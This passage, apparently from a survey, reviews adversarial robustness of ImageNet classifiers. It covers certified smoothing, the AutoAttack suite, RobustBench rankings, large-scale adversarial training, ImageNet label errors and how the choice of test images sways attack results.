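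Larger radii need either more noise, which hides the object, or a more lopsided vote. The radius is also limited because the vote is estimated from a sample. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the true share could be as low as 99.993% (at 99.9% confidence), so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Covering every change allowed by the usual L∞ budget of 4/255 requires an L2 radius of 6.1. With σ = 1, the network would have to give the same answer for all but about one in two billion copies, and confirming that would take billions of copies per photograph.

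According to Shafahi and colleagues, the first certified defence for ImageNet reached 12% accuracy at an L2 radius of 3. They equate that radius with an L∞ budget of about 2/255, at which their own network reached 43%. The 12% is guaranteed, whereas the 43% was measured only against the attacks they tried. The certificate also covers changes that the L∞ budget excludes, such as turning three black pixels white.

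Recent versions of randomized smoothing clean up each noisy copy of an image with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, so the classifier doesn't need special training. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combines such a model with a ready-made transformer that has 88.6% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. It reports that extra denoising steps can hurt because each one adds randomness. Taking a majority of five denoised versions instead of using one lowered clean accuracy but raised certified accuracy, because it made the vote on easy photographs more lopsided.

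*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) compares defences on MNIST with σ = 0.25. At a radius of 0.75, plain smoothing certified 69.0% of digits, and diffusion denoising with a ready-made classifier certified 90.2%. None of the methods certified any digits at a radius of 1, which is larger than the maximum radius that can be certified with that amount of noise.

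## How robust are the best ImageNet classifiers now?

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports what still appears to be the highest robust accuracy for ImageNet. Its best classifier gets 71.0% of test images right when an attacker may change every colour value by up to 4/255, and 83.9% without an attack. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s score about 33% to 36% under the same attack. The scores under attack are comparable because they were all measured using AutoAttack with the same 4/255 limit, whereas the teams that proposed defences between 2016 and 2019 mostly chose their own attacks.

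### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020. It sets the number of steps, the step size and the loss, so researchers can't make a defence look strong by choosing them badly.

Its first attack is auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps and checks at set points whether the loss is still rising. If not, it halves the step size and returns to the best altered picture so far. The loss is cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss.

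Attacks that follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can stall when a network is very confident. Suppose the three highest class scores are 6, 4 and 2, and the 6 belongs to the right class. Counting only these three classes, the right one gets a probability of 87%, and the attack can use the gradient to lower it. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every prediction the same, but the probability comes so close to 100% that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, so it no longer gives the attack a direction in which to change the image.

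The second attack is APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides one gap between scores by another:

DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the right class, z_w is the highest score of any wrong class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, the ratio is −0.5 before and after the multiplication, and it becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest score. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes one at a time. Any wrong answer counts as a success, whether or not it is the targeted class.

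The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. At each step it treats the boundary between two classes as flat and moves towards the nearest point on it, while staying close to the original image. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can find errors that gradient masking hides. It recolours randomly placed squares in the image and keeps each change that brings the classifier closer to an error.

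The four attacks run one after another, each only on the images the classifier still gets right. An image counts as robust only if the classifier gets it right under all four. The 2017 contest instead ranked defences by their average over many attacks. Robust classifiers take longer to test because more of their images go through every attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, counted about 2,800 forward and backward passes per image for a classifier with 27.7% robust accuracy and about 5,350 for one with 53.9%.

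AutoAttack also has a larger "plus" version, which adds an untargeted form of FAB and an untargeted APGD attack on the DLR loss. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tried it on an ImageNet classifier trained to keep the gradient of its loss small, a method that could plausibly cause gradient masking. The plus version raised the attack's success by only 0.08% and took more than five times as much computation.

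### What RobustBench allows

In 2019, Dong and colleagues compared defences over a range of perturbation budgets. RobustBench, which started in 2020, uses a single budget (4/255 under the L∞ norm for ImageNet) so that it can rank models. It tests them on a fixed set of 5,000 validation images, few enough that chance can shift a score by about a point.

A fixed attack isn't tailored to new defences. Researchers can design an attack for each defence, as Athalye and colleagues did, but RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* points out that this is time-consuming and can't be standardised. RobustBench therefore restricts which models it accepts. A model's gradients with respect to the image must not be zero in general, which excludes, for example, defences that round colours. The model must always give the same output for the same image, which excludes random resizing.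 It also must not run an optimisation while classifying, as some defences do to find a cleaner version of the image.

These rules exclude some defences that work, such as randomised smoothing, which breaks the second rule because it relies on random noise. As a result, RobustBench mostly ranks adversarially trained networks. It also accepts results from stronger or specially designed attacks, and its tables list both the AutoAttack score and the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

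### From 33% to 60%

The table shows AutoAttack scores collected by Wang and colleagues and by Singh, Croce and Hein in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023). An epoch is one pass through the 1.28 million training photographs.

| Classifier | Weights | Epochs | Attack steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 100 | 3 | 65.9% | 33.2% |
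| XCiT-S12 | 26 million | 110 | 1 | 72.3% | 41.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 29 million | 300 | 3 | 72.7% | 50.2% |
| XCiT-L12 | 104 million | 110 | 1 | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| ViT-B | 87 million | 300 | 2 | 76.6% | 53.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 89 million | 250 | 3 | 75.2% | 56.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L (ARES) | 198 million | 300 | 3 | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| Swin-L (ARES) | 197 million | 300 | 3 | 78.9% | 59.6% |

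Larger ResNets did somewhat better than ResNet-50. A wide version with 69 million weights reached 38.1%, and a ResNet-101 reached 41.0%. The 47.0% that Qin and colleagues reported for a ResNet-152 in 2019 isn't comparable with these results, because they used a different attack and only 1,000 images.

Vision transformers brought little improvement at first. One group trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT of similar size with comparable recipes, and the ResNet reached 35.5% and the ViT 36.6%. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal then developed a recipe for XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares types of feature across the whole image instead of comparing patches. They altered the training images only mildly, raised the perturbation budget gradually at the start, and used strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Their small XCiT reached 41.8%, with only a one-step attack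 on each training batch. They found that heavier alterations to the images worsened results, and that a ConvNeXt failed to train with them.

Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by starting adversarial training from an ordinary ImageNet classifier instead of from random weights. That classifier has almost no robustness, but it already recognises the objects, which makes early training much easier. Heavy augmentation, including methods that blend two photographs or paste part of one into another, then worked from the beginning.

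They also replaced the first layer, which cuts the picture into patches, with a convolutional stem, a short stack of filters that shrink the picture in stages. The stem has four layers for the ViT and two for ConvNeXt. The table shows the robust accuracy of small networks trained with a two-step attack, as they added each change to the training.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T with stem | ViT-S | ViT-S with stem |
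|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, mild augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinary classifier | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Add heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| Train for 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The stem adds about four points to the fully trained ViT but only about one to ConvNeXt. The three training changes add between 11 and 14 points to every network, though the ViTs gain almost nothing from heavy augmentation until they also train for longer. A stronger training attack adds much less. After 50 epochs, the ConvNeXt with a stem reached 46.4% when trained with one attack step and 47.5% with two.

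Singh and colleagues achieved another gain without further training by enlarging the test pictures from 224 to 256 pixels on each side. This raised the robust accuracy of a ConvNeXt-B from 56.1% to 57.3%. Larger pictures give an attacker more values to change, but the network also recognizes them better, and at 4/255 this benefit outweighed the disadvantage. At 8/255 and 320 pixels, however, robust accuracy was 2.5 points lower than at 224 pixels.

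The ARES models, which come from a benchmarking project that grew out of the work of Dong and colleagues, show how much training matters. A Swin-B that an earlier group trained for 90 epochs reached 48.1%, while the ARES version, trained for 300 epochs, reached 56.2%. The larger ARES Swin-L reached 59.6%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which uses the ARES Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, notes that these models had longer training and stronger augmentation than the robust ResNet-101 it compares them with. The improvement since the ResNets therefore reflects training as well as network design.

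A method called MIMIR makes pretraining adversarial too. It hides many of an image's patches, perturbs the image, and trains a transformer to reconstruct the clean original. The transformer then undergoes ordinary adversarial training. Because it has already learned to ignore perturbations, it is meant to be a better starting point than a network pretrained only on clean images.

### A billion images

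All the classifiers in the first table learned robustness from ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. Wang and colleagues also used DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. Their largest network, a ViT-g, has about a billion weights, five times as many as Swin-L.

Web pictures have captions instead of class labels, so the researchers used part of CLIP, a pair of networks that convert pictures and texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for matching pairs. They kept a trained text network fixed and trained only the image network. For each batch, the attack perturbed the pictures to move their lists away from those of their own captions and towards those of other captions, and training then adjusted the image network to reverse the shift. The image network can therefore learn from any captioned picture, whether or not it belongs to one of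 ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Wang and colleagues first trained on small pictures to save computation. The ViT-g divides an image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so a picture 84 pixels wide has 36 patches, compared with 256 at the usual width of 224. The model trained on 5.12 billion samples at the small size with a two-step attack. It then trained with a three-step attack on 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336. Training took about 12 times as much computation as it did for the ARES Swin-L. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-size pictures and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much.

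Tests on a smaller ViT-B show why the short second stage is necessary. After training only at 112 pixels, the model had 39.3% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Another 20 epochs of training at full size, with a stronger attack, raised this to 52.5%. Training at full size from the start gave 54.5% but took about four times as much computation in the first stage.

The next table, also based on 20-step PGD, shows how the gains depend on the network and the data. ImageNet-21K is a larger subset of the full ImageNet database, with about 13 million photographs. LAION-400M is another collection of captioned web pictures.

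| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Samples in the first stage | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 256 million | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | none | 256 million | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | none | 256 million | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
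| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H adds only 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21K it adds 2.2, so a larger network seems to help only when the training images are more varied. The two ViT-L rows with 256 million samples show that more variety raises the score even when the total number of samples stays the same. The last two rows change several things at once, so the table can't separate the effect of the web data from that of longer training. After the final stage at 336 pixels, ViT-H reached 69.8% under AutoAttack and ViT-g reached 71.0%.

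Part of the rise in robust accuracy reflects better recognition. The ViT-g misclassifies 16.1% of the images without an attack and another 12.9% under AutoAttack, so the attack succeeds on about 15% of the images the model first classified correctly. That rate is about 24% for the ARES Swin-L and 50% for the ResNet-50 in the first table. The ViT-g therefore resists attacks better and also recognises more objects, but its five-point lead over Swin-L in clean accuracy is nearly half the size of its 11.4-point lead in robust accuracy.

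### The record and the ranking

The most robust classifier, the ViT-g, is missing from RobustBench, the best-known ranking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 30 defended ImageNet models on RobustBench in July 2026. The highest AutoAttack score among them was 62.12%, nearly nine points below the ViT-g's, and the newest entry dated from 2024. The ViT-g's weights are available from the project's code page, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), so anyone could test or submit the model.

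Even the 62.12% may be too high. It belongs to a Swin-L with MeanSparse, which replaces a feature inside the network with its average value when the two are close. This is meant to erase small perturbations, but it also blocks gradients through the features it replaces. The CIFAR versions of MeanSparse have been attacked with a technique that Athalye and colleagues had used on earlier defences, which substitutes a usable gradient for the missing one. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under the adapted attack, slightly below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, it lists a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, again slightly below the unmodified network.

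On ImageNet, MeanSparse appears to add about 2.5 points to Swin-L's robust accuracy. If the adapted attack lowered accuracy there by as much as it did on the two CIFAR datasets, almost all of that gain would disappear, so the ARES Swin-L's 59.6% is a safer figure for the best classifier trained only on ImageNet.

A more recent add-on, from *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026), has a similar problem. It replaces the last layer of several robust classifiers with one that measures how far an image's features are from typical features of each class. This raised one classifier's score from 58.3% to 60.6%. The new layer computes some of those typical features from its own initial predictions for the current batch of images. A small change in the input can flip a prediction and abruptly change the result, which disrupts gradient attacks. The paper therefore uses its own attack. It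 also uses its own set of 5,000 images, so the score isn't directly comparable with the others.

### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean accuracy, but seldom the clean accuracy of a comparable ordinary classifier. Bunzel calculated the difference between the two for every defended ImageNet model on RobustBench. The defended models average 73.1% clean accuracy.

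| Ordinary classifier used for comparison | Its clean accuracy | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 83.1% (median) | −8.5 points |
| Median of a public list of ImageNet results | 82.6% | −9.5 points |
| Best on that list | 91.0% | −17.9 points |

The comparison between models with the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training on accuracy. Individual results range from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. The 17.9-point difference instead measures how much accuracy a company would give up by choosing a typical robust model over the best ordinary one. That ordinary model, CoCa, was trained on billions of additional images, whereas 29 of the 30 robust models used no data beyond ImageNet. Bunzel also made comparisons meant to exclude models trained on extra data, but the best score in them is still 91.0%, so the filter evidently didn't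 remove CoCa.

The 8.5-point loss may be an underestimate. For networks in PyTorch's catalogue, Bunzel used the older, less accurate weights. Many of the robust models were trained for a long time with heavy augmentation, much as the newer weights were, so a fairer comparison would use the newer weights and show a larger loss for some networks.

The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training has shrunk over time. Robust models from 2019 have a mean clean accuracy of 62.6%, and those from 2024 have 77.4%. The ViT-g's 83.9% is higher than the median ordinary classifier on Bunzel's list but about seven points below the best. Its training data came mostly from the web, so its high clean accuracy doesn't show that adversarial training no longer reduces accuracy. Testing that would require comparing it with an ordinary ViT-g trained on the same pictures.

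### Is one fixed test enough?

Researchers have already found attacks that do slightly better than AutoAttack. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, but a class with a high score isn't always the easiest to reach. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) introduces an attack, MALT, that also considers how quickly the gap between the right and wrong classes' scores closes as the picture changes, then runs ordinary APGD against the most promising classes. MALT's main advantage for now is speed, as it was about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet. It also fooled every robust model in the study on more images, though the improvement can be tiny. According to RobustBench, it lowered the leading CIFAR-100 model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%.

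Scionis and colleagues object to the single budget. They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013. Write d(x) for the size of the smallest successful change to image x. The robust accuracy at any budget is then

ρ(ε) = the share of images with d(x) > ε

so one set of attacks gives the whole curve. They selected a combination of such attacks and compared it with AutoAttack on ten ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 images.

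At the usual budget of 4/255, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on eight of the ten, equal on one and weaker on one. The results never differed by more than 0.9 percentage points, even though the new combination could use up to 12,000 passes per image and AutoAttack needed fewer than 5,400. That suggests AutoAttack is close to the limit of current gradient attacks at 4/255. The evidence isn't fully independent, because part of the new combination is a modified APGD.

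The choice of budget has a larger effect. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, all ten classifiers moved by at least two places in the ranking. They found only one pair that changed order above 4/255, so most of the reordering probably happens at smaller budgets. The budget also affects how robust a single classifier looks. The ConvNeXt-B that Singh and colleagues trained with a two-step attack scores 75.9% on clean images, 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255 and 30.4% at 8/255.

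To rank defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues compare areas under the curves:

defence score = area under the model's curve / area under the best possible curve

The best possible curve takes, for each image, the largest d(x) that any of the models achieves. At 4/255, three classifiers had almost the same robust accuracy, with 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0%. The classifier with 53.9% ranked fourth by area, scoring 75.0 out of 100, while the one with 53.8% ranked first with 83.9. The ranking by area contains more information, but it still depends on the choice of budgets. It gives equal weight to every budget up to the largest in the comparison, including budgets that may not matter to anyone using the classifier. The score can also change when another model is added to the pool. For a known threat, the curve itself is more useful than either ranking.

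Some errors come from the software. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reported that attacks are much weaker with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, probably because 16-bit arithmetic rounds away small gradients. It therefore uses 32-bit numbers throughout, unlike an earlier study it compares its results with. It also runs AutoAttack with only two loss functions, so an AutoAttack score doesn't always come from all four standard attacks. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* found small differences from RobustBench's published scores because it used newer software libraries. Papers should state the numerical precision, the software versions and the exact set of attacks, especially when they claim an improvement of a point or less.

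*RobustBlack* found that classifiers with better AutoAttack scores were generally also better at resisting black-box attacks, in which the attacker has less access to the classifier. This pattern did not hold among the four most robust classifiers. One of these is the combination of a robust and an ordinary network, which transfer attacks fooled unusually often.

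## How far does a score depend on ImageNet's own images and labels?

A robust accuracy score counts an answer as right only if it matches ImageNet's official label, so it depends on the photographs and labels as well as the classifier. The most recent audit found that about 12% of the validation labels are wrong and that a third of the images have more than one right answer. Many successful attacks only change the classifier's answer to a very similar class, such as another breed of dog. The choice of photographs matters fairly little when researchers draw them at random, but choosing easy or hard ones can move an attack's success rate from under 2% to almost 90%.

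### What the label audits found

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the people who labeled ImageNet voted on one proposed label at a time instead of choosing among the 1,000 classes. Someone asked whether a school bus is a "passenger car" may well say yes. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues found a school bus with that label and a feather boa labeled "quill". They also found crowded desks whose label names only one of the objects, and pairs of classes with no real difference between them, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "laptop" and "notebook".

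Beyer and colleagues then collected new labels for the validation set. Six networks proposed labels for each image, and the team kept the original label without further checks where all six agreed with it. Five people judged every proposed label for the other 24,889 images. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the team discarded the remaining 3,163 images because no label had enough support. A classifier's answer counts as correct if it matches any of an image's new labels. The original labels score 90.02% by this measure, slightly less than the two best single networks in the study (90.54% and 90.55%).

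In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels by comparing the official labels with the probabilities from a ResNet-50. Five workers then reviewed each of the 5,440 flagged images. For 2,916 of them, or 5.83% of the validation set, the workers did not confirm the official label as the only correct one. Of these images, 1,428 had a clear replacement label, 597 showed both the official class and the class the program suggested, 293 showed neither, and the workers could not agree on the other 598. Nobody checked the images that the program did not flag, so 5.83% is a lower bound.

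Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, went through all 50,000 images. Their seven annotators worked on related classes together, with suggestions from several models, and drew boxes around the objects that stand out at first sight. The published counts imply about 6,040 wrong labels:

- 2,763 images show a single listed class, but not the official one;
- 1,387 show several listed classes, none of which is the official one;
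- 1,886 show nothing from the 1,000 classes.

One image labeled "Saharan horned viper" actually shows a sidewinder, a snake that looks nearly identical. The team confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The team's own labels aren't final either, because the annotators are not wildlife experts, the models' suggestions may have influenced them, and a second round of checks is still under way.

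Audits disagree most about how many images have several valid labels. Volkov and colleagues report a rate of 33.3%, and rates between 11.0% and 21.6% for four earlier audits. The rate depends on how closely annotators look. The team first asked annotators for every visible object, but changed the instructions when they started finding socks and car wheels a few dozen pixels across. Estimates of wrong labels also vary. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), a review from the same group, gives about 20%. The 12% estimate seems the best supported, since it comes from people who looked at every image.

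### What a wrong label does to robust accuracy

The table below shows predictions for some photographs before and after an attack. The predictions are invented, but the photographs and labels resemble cases that Beyer and colleagues found.

| Photograph | Official label | Answer before the attack | Answer under attack | Official result | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | passenger car | school bus | school bus | Wrong from the start | The right answer survived |
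| School bus | passenger car | passenger car | passenger car | Robust | The answer was wrong throughout |
| School bus | passenger car | passenger car | school bus | Attack succeeded | The attack corrected an error |
| Desk with monitor and mouse | monitor | monitor | mouse | Attack succeeded | Both answers were right |
| Sunglasses | sunglass | sunglass | sunglasses | Attack succeeded | Both answers were right |

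Label problems can therefore raise or lower robust accuracy. Many papers exclude images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, but that removes only the case in the first row.

The second and third rows require a classifier that repeats the official wrong label. EVA-02, the most accurate network that Volkov and colleagues tested, does this on at least a third of the 4,150 mislabeled images. It matches the official label on 91.33% of the 48,114 images that show a listed class, or about 43,940 images. Given its accuracy on the correctly labeled images, at most 42,570 of those matches can come from them, so the other 1,370 or so must come from mislabeled images. EVA-02 gives the corrected label on about another third of the mislabeled images. The training labels came from the same procedure as the validation labels, so a network can learn the procedure's labeling patterns along with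 the objects.

Beyer and colleagues found the same tendency in pictures with several objects. Photographs labeled "desktop computer", for example, usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the official one 29.9% of the time, but two of the best networks matched it 71.1% of the time. They had evidently learned which of several valid labels ImageNet tends to use. To change such an answer, an attacker only has to make the network pick a different valid label, without making it misidentify any object.

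None of the three audits measured accuracy under attack, so the effect on robust accuracy is unknown. Correcting the wrong labels could change robust accuracy by at most about 12 points, and probably by much less, because some of the errors cancel out. Accepting every valid label could only raise the score on a given set of adversarial examples. On clean images the gain can be large. ResNet-50's accuracy rises from 76.1% to 82.9% with the labels of Beyer and colleagues, and *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that a study of the remaining errors on images with several labels found that nearly half were other valid answers.

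Comparisons between classifiers are less affected, since all the classifiers are scored against the same labels. When Northcutt and colleagues removed or corrected the label errors they had found, the ranking of ImageNet models did not change. Small gaps are less reliable. In the study by Beyer and colleagues, one of the two best networks leads the other by 0.83 points on the official labels and by 0.01 on the new ones. Among the more accurate half of their models, a one-point gain on the official labels corresponded to a gain of only about half a point on the new labels. If one robust classifier leads another by a point or less, the difference could likewise come from the labels.

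### Where the wrong answers land

Even with perfect labels, an attack can succeed without causing a serious mistake. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied which wrong classes a network predicts when an adversarial example transfers to it. They used AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two sizes of vision transformer, and kept the 19,025 validation images that all seven networks classified correctly. They built adversarial examples on each network with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small L2 change that puts the attacker's class clearly ahead of the others. In total, 289,244 examples fooled a network other than the one they were built on.

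In 71.1% of these cases, the victim's wrong answer was already among its five most likely classes for the source image. The most likely class was the correct one, so each of these wrong answers was one of just four classes, out of 999 possible wrong ones. Ozbulak and colleagues also used WordNet, the hierarchy behind ImageNet's classes, to check whether the wrong answer belonged to the same group as the right one. The last column below gives the rate for a victim that picks a wrong class at random.

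| Group of the source image | Classes in the group | Wrong answer in the same group | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Snakes | 17 | 53.1% | 1.6% |
| Cats | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Motor vehicles | 22 | 47.2% | 2.1% |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Canines are also overrepresented among the transferred examples. They make up 13% of the source images but 18% of the transferred examples, probably because there are so many similar classes that a picture of a dog can be misclassified as.

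The last row shows a limit of this method. WordNet groups classes by meaning, and mechanisms need not look alike. Yet when an attack on a mechanism transferred, the wrong answer was still among the victim's top five classes 63.8% of the time. The network ranked these wrong classes highly even though WordNet does not place them close to the correct one.

Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that many untargeted successes are plausible misclassifications, but their method of making examples favours that result. The examples came from an earlier experiment by the same group, which *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) describes in more detail. At every step of an attack, the researchers checked whether the other networks had changed their answers, and they saved the example with the smallest change that fooled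 a network. A picture that has only just crossed a boundary will usually be in a neighbouring class. Most attacks continue until they have used all their steps, by which point the same picture might have reached a more distant class. The 71.1% therefore applies to pictures changed barely enough to fool a network, and it may be too high for ordinary attacks.

The smallest-change rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The attacks targeted a randomly chosen class, which was seldom a neighbour, yet the victim models mostly predicted a neighbour. The perturbation apparently lowered the victim's score for the correct class without transferring the target class, so the victim predicted its runner-up class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) also reports that ordinary untargeted attacks tend to make models classify cats as dogs. Rerunning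 the attacks at the full budget and counting the classes again would show how much the rule contributed.

All seven networks were undefended, and the share of near misses could be even higher on an adversarially trained classifier. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) attacked an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, aiming at each of the nine wrong classes in turn. It was harder to move an image into a different broad category than into another class of the same category, especially on the adversarially trained network. This may not hold for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

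The near misses are also poor evidence of what an attacker with full access to an undefended network can do. In *Confusing Deep Convolution Networks by Relabelling* (2015), researchers altered ten images from every class to try to make a network assign them to each of the 999 other classes. Very small changes were enough for 98.7% of the class pairs, although cropping, shifting or mirroring the picture restored the right label. Such an attacker can get a terrier labelled as almost anything, so a result full of swapped breeds mostly reflects the weakness of transferred attacks.

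### Counting only the serious errors

A targeted attack is one remedy, and Kurakin and colleagues aimed theirs at the least likely class for this reason. But targeted attacks are easier for a defence to withstand, and somebody still has to choose the target. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) compares several automatic ways to pick the class most or least similar to the right one. WordNet and CLIP, which pairs an image network with a text network, were better at finding close classes than text-only models, while language models and CLIP were better at finding distant ones. Two papers that both report a "targeted success rate" can have used targets of very different difficulty.

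The alternative is to keep the attack untargeted and count an error only if the predicted class falls outside the true class's broader group. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines a hierarchical adversarial example as one that causes such an error. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) uses a dataset, Restricted ImageNet, in which similar classes are already merged. Its 118 dog classes become a single "dog" class, so confusing two breeds can't count as an error. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) keeps the detailed classes but grades each mistake by how close the predicted and true classes are in a hierarchy.

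Grouping similar classes changes the results a lot. Of the 53,294 transferred examples made from canine pictures, only 8,205 (15.4%) were classified outside the canine group. For motor vehicles the share is 52.8%. But a group can be too broad to be useful. Only 10.7% of the examples made from artefacts were classified outside the artefact branch, but that branch has 522 classes, so a teapot misclassified as an airliner still falls within it.

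Regrouping the results of an ordinary attack also flatters the classifier. The attack had no reason to leave the group, and may have stopped at the first wrong breed. To measure robustness at the level of groups, the attacker should aim to get out of the group G, for example by raising this difference between class scores:

L = (highest score of any class outside G) − (highest score of any class in G)

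The difference is positive once the predicted label is outside the group. The same formula works for pictures with several valid labels if G is the set of those labels.

Whether a confusion between similar classes should count as an error depends on the use. A wrong breed is a complete failure for an app that identifies dog breeds, but a weapons filter still works if it mistakes one kind of rifle for another. RobustBench counts any prediction other than the official label as an error, and AutoAttack targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which are often similar to the correct one. A robust classifier therefore probably gets the general category right more often than its RobustBench score indicates.

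### Easy and hard photographs

Ozbulak and colleagues tested how much the choice of source photographs affects whether adversarial examples transfer between networks. Their seven networks form 42 pairs of surrogate and victim, so each photograph had 42 chances to yield a transferred example. Averaged over three attacks (PGD, Carlini–Wagner and MI-FGSM), 585 photographs yielded one fewer than five times and 1,743 did so more than 25 times.

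The researchers then drew 1,000 of the 19,025 photographs at random 10,000 times and calculated the success rate for each draw. They report that the highest and lowest rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points, but one of their detailed results has a gap of 13.6 points. When they attacked SqueezeNet with PGD examples built on AlexNet, the rate ranged from 41.2% to 54.8%, with an average of 47.8%.

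The 12.5-point gap between the highest and lowest rates is about what chance alone would produce. For a rate near 48% and 1,000 photographs, the standard error is 1.6 points. Among 10,000 draws, the highest and lowest rates usually lie almost four standard errors from the average, which makes a gap of about 12 points. Two draws chosen at random will differ by less than 4.5 points in 95% of cases, and a researcher who draws once is very unlikely to get either extreme.

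Selection that isn't random is a much bigger danger. Ozbulak and colleagues sorted the photographs by a simple measure of doubt:

Q = probability of the second most likely class / probability of the most likely class

If a network gives "terrier" 50% and "spaniel" 45%, Q is 0.9. If it gives them 95% and 1%, Q is about 0.01. PGD examples built on a large vision transformer and tested on AlexNet had an average success rate of 1.7% for the tenth of the photographs with the lowest Q and 88.2% for the tenth with the highest Q. The average for all photographs was 34.2%.

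Researchers can select photographs like this without meaning to. The 19,025 images are the 38% of the validation set that seven networks, including the rather inaccurate AlexNet, all classified correctly, so the hardest pictures were excluded before any attack began. Adding another network to the comparison can only shrink the set. The photographs from the 2017 contest, which are easier to classify than ImageNet's own, may have the same bias. *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (2020) warns that a test set with many robust images can make a defence look better than it is.

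Networks can misclassify some photographs after small changes that aren't designed to fool them. Ozbulak and colleagues tested two kinds of random noise and a uniform shift in pixel values, which they call a change in contrast but which actually changes brightness. They kept all three within the limit they set for their attacks, 38/255. For 9,615 of the 19,025 photographs, at least one network's prediction changed. This criterion is easy to meet, because each photograph was tested in dozens of altered versions on seven networks, and a single error was enough. Still, adversarial images made from these photographs transferred to other networks far more often than those made from the rest.

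*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors under random noise and adversarial examples are two signs of the same weakness. On this view, a fragile photograph lies close to a boundary between classes, so many kinds of change will move it across. When testing an attack, it is therefore useful to report the error rate under random noise of the same size. If noise alone causes errors on 20% of the photographs, an attack that succeeds on 30% is not very impressive.

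### How large is the sampling error?

A robust accuracy p, measured on n randomly drawn photographs, has a standard error of

√( p · (1 − p) / n )

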